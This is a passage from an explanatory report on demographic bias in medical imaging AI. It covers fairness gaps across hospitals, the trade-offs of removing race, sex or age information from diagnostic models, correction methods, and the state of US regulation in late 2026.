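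The 2025 study of vision-language models found a similar reversal. CheXzero had smaller gaps than an ordinary supervised network on MIMIC-CXR, where both had an AUC of about 0.85, but generally larger gaps on the other datasets. Accuracy can also fall in a new setting. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes a detector of diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because of lower-quality cameras.

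Developers usually have to choose a model before seeing data from the next hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, considering only models with an AUC close to that of the best ordinarily trained model. On average, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between patient groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal of group information transferred best to new hospitals.

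This result is the best available argument for reducing encoding even when nobody has shown reliance. It is an average over 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and attribute, many of which share the same models and images, so it is less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. For race, it depends on a single outside collection, because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. A hospital could easily be an exception, and MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Haoran Zhang, a lead author, advising hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own patients.

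### When the attribute carries real risk

Researchers disagree about whether a model should lose demographic information that helps it diagnose. In the example with two groups, the model that used group membership missed 85 sick patients, compared with 100 for the model without it, and gave 39 fewer false alarms. Removing group membership would equalise the miss rates, but 38 more sick people in group 1 would go undiagnosed, while 23 more in group 2 would be diagnosed.

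Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect, so they don't recommend removing all demographic information. Sex, for example, is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer. Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equal error rates can make a model worse for some patients without making it better for anyone. Removing information about age from an image of the eye may also remove signs of glaucoma, because of the overlap Sharma describes.

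The case for removing an attribute is strongest when it stands in for something else. Race may be associated with a disease through poverty or access to care, and Yang and colleagues note that such links vary between places and over time. A model that learned the link in Boston may apply it in a city where it does not hold. A disease rate from hospital records may also be too low because doctors missed cases, and a model that uses that rate will keep missing them. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have given up race-based clinical tools.

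A doctor may also count the same fact twice. Suppose a patient in group 2 has a real risk of 10%, and the model's score already accounts for the group's low disease rate. A doctor who doesn't know this may lower the score again for the same reason and arrive at less than 4%. Leaving the attribute out of the image model and having the doctor or a separate formula add it avoids this problem. It also lets the hospital see how much the attribute contributes and stop using it if necessary.

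The measurements in earlier sections suggest that whether to remove demographic information depends on the attribute. Removing linearly encoded race information barely lowered AUC in Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray study. Removing age and sex reduced the performance of Sharma's glaucoma models much more on one collection, although matching showed that the drop came from losing a shortcut. For age and sex, a developer should run the matched test first and keep the information if an overlap appears. For race, anyone who wants to keep the information should have to justify it, because the causes behind racial differences can usually be measured in other ways and racial categories are crude.

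The right correction depends on what caused the gap. If the records are biased, the data needs new labels, which none of the training methods above can replace. If a group has too few examples, more slides or a better foundation model can help. If the model has been shown to use a shortcut, balanced sampling and adversarial removal are suitable. With any method, the hospital should compare each group's error rates and calibration before and after the correction, using its own patients and decision threshold, and repeat the comparison when its scanners or patient population change.

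### US rules in late 2026

No federal rule appears to require developers to show that an image classifier works equally well across racial groups. As of 2024, the Food and Drug Administration did not require testing on data from other hospitals, according to Yang and colleagues. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that fewer than 30% of authorised AI devices disclosed the demographics of their training data. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools that use race, sex or age. It is unclear how far that rule still applies, or whether it covers a model that infers race from pixels. Other protections have weakened. A 2026 Department of Health and Human Services rule ended the use of disparate impact (unequal harm without proof of intent) as a test of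 racial discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). In October 2026 the department also cut 14 certification criteria for health software and revised seven, according to Anuja Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.
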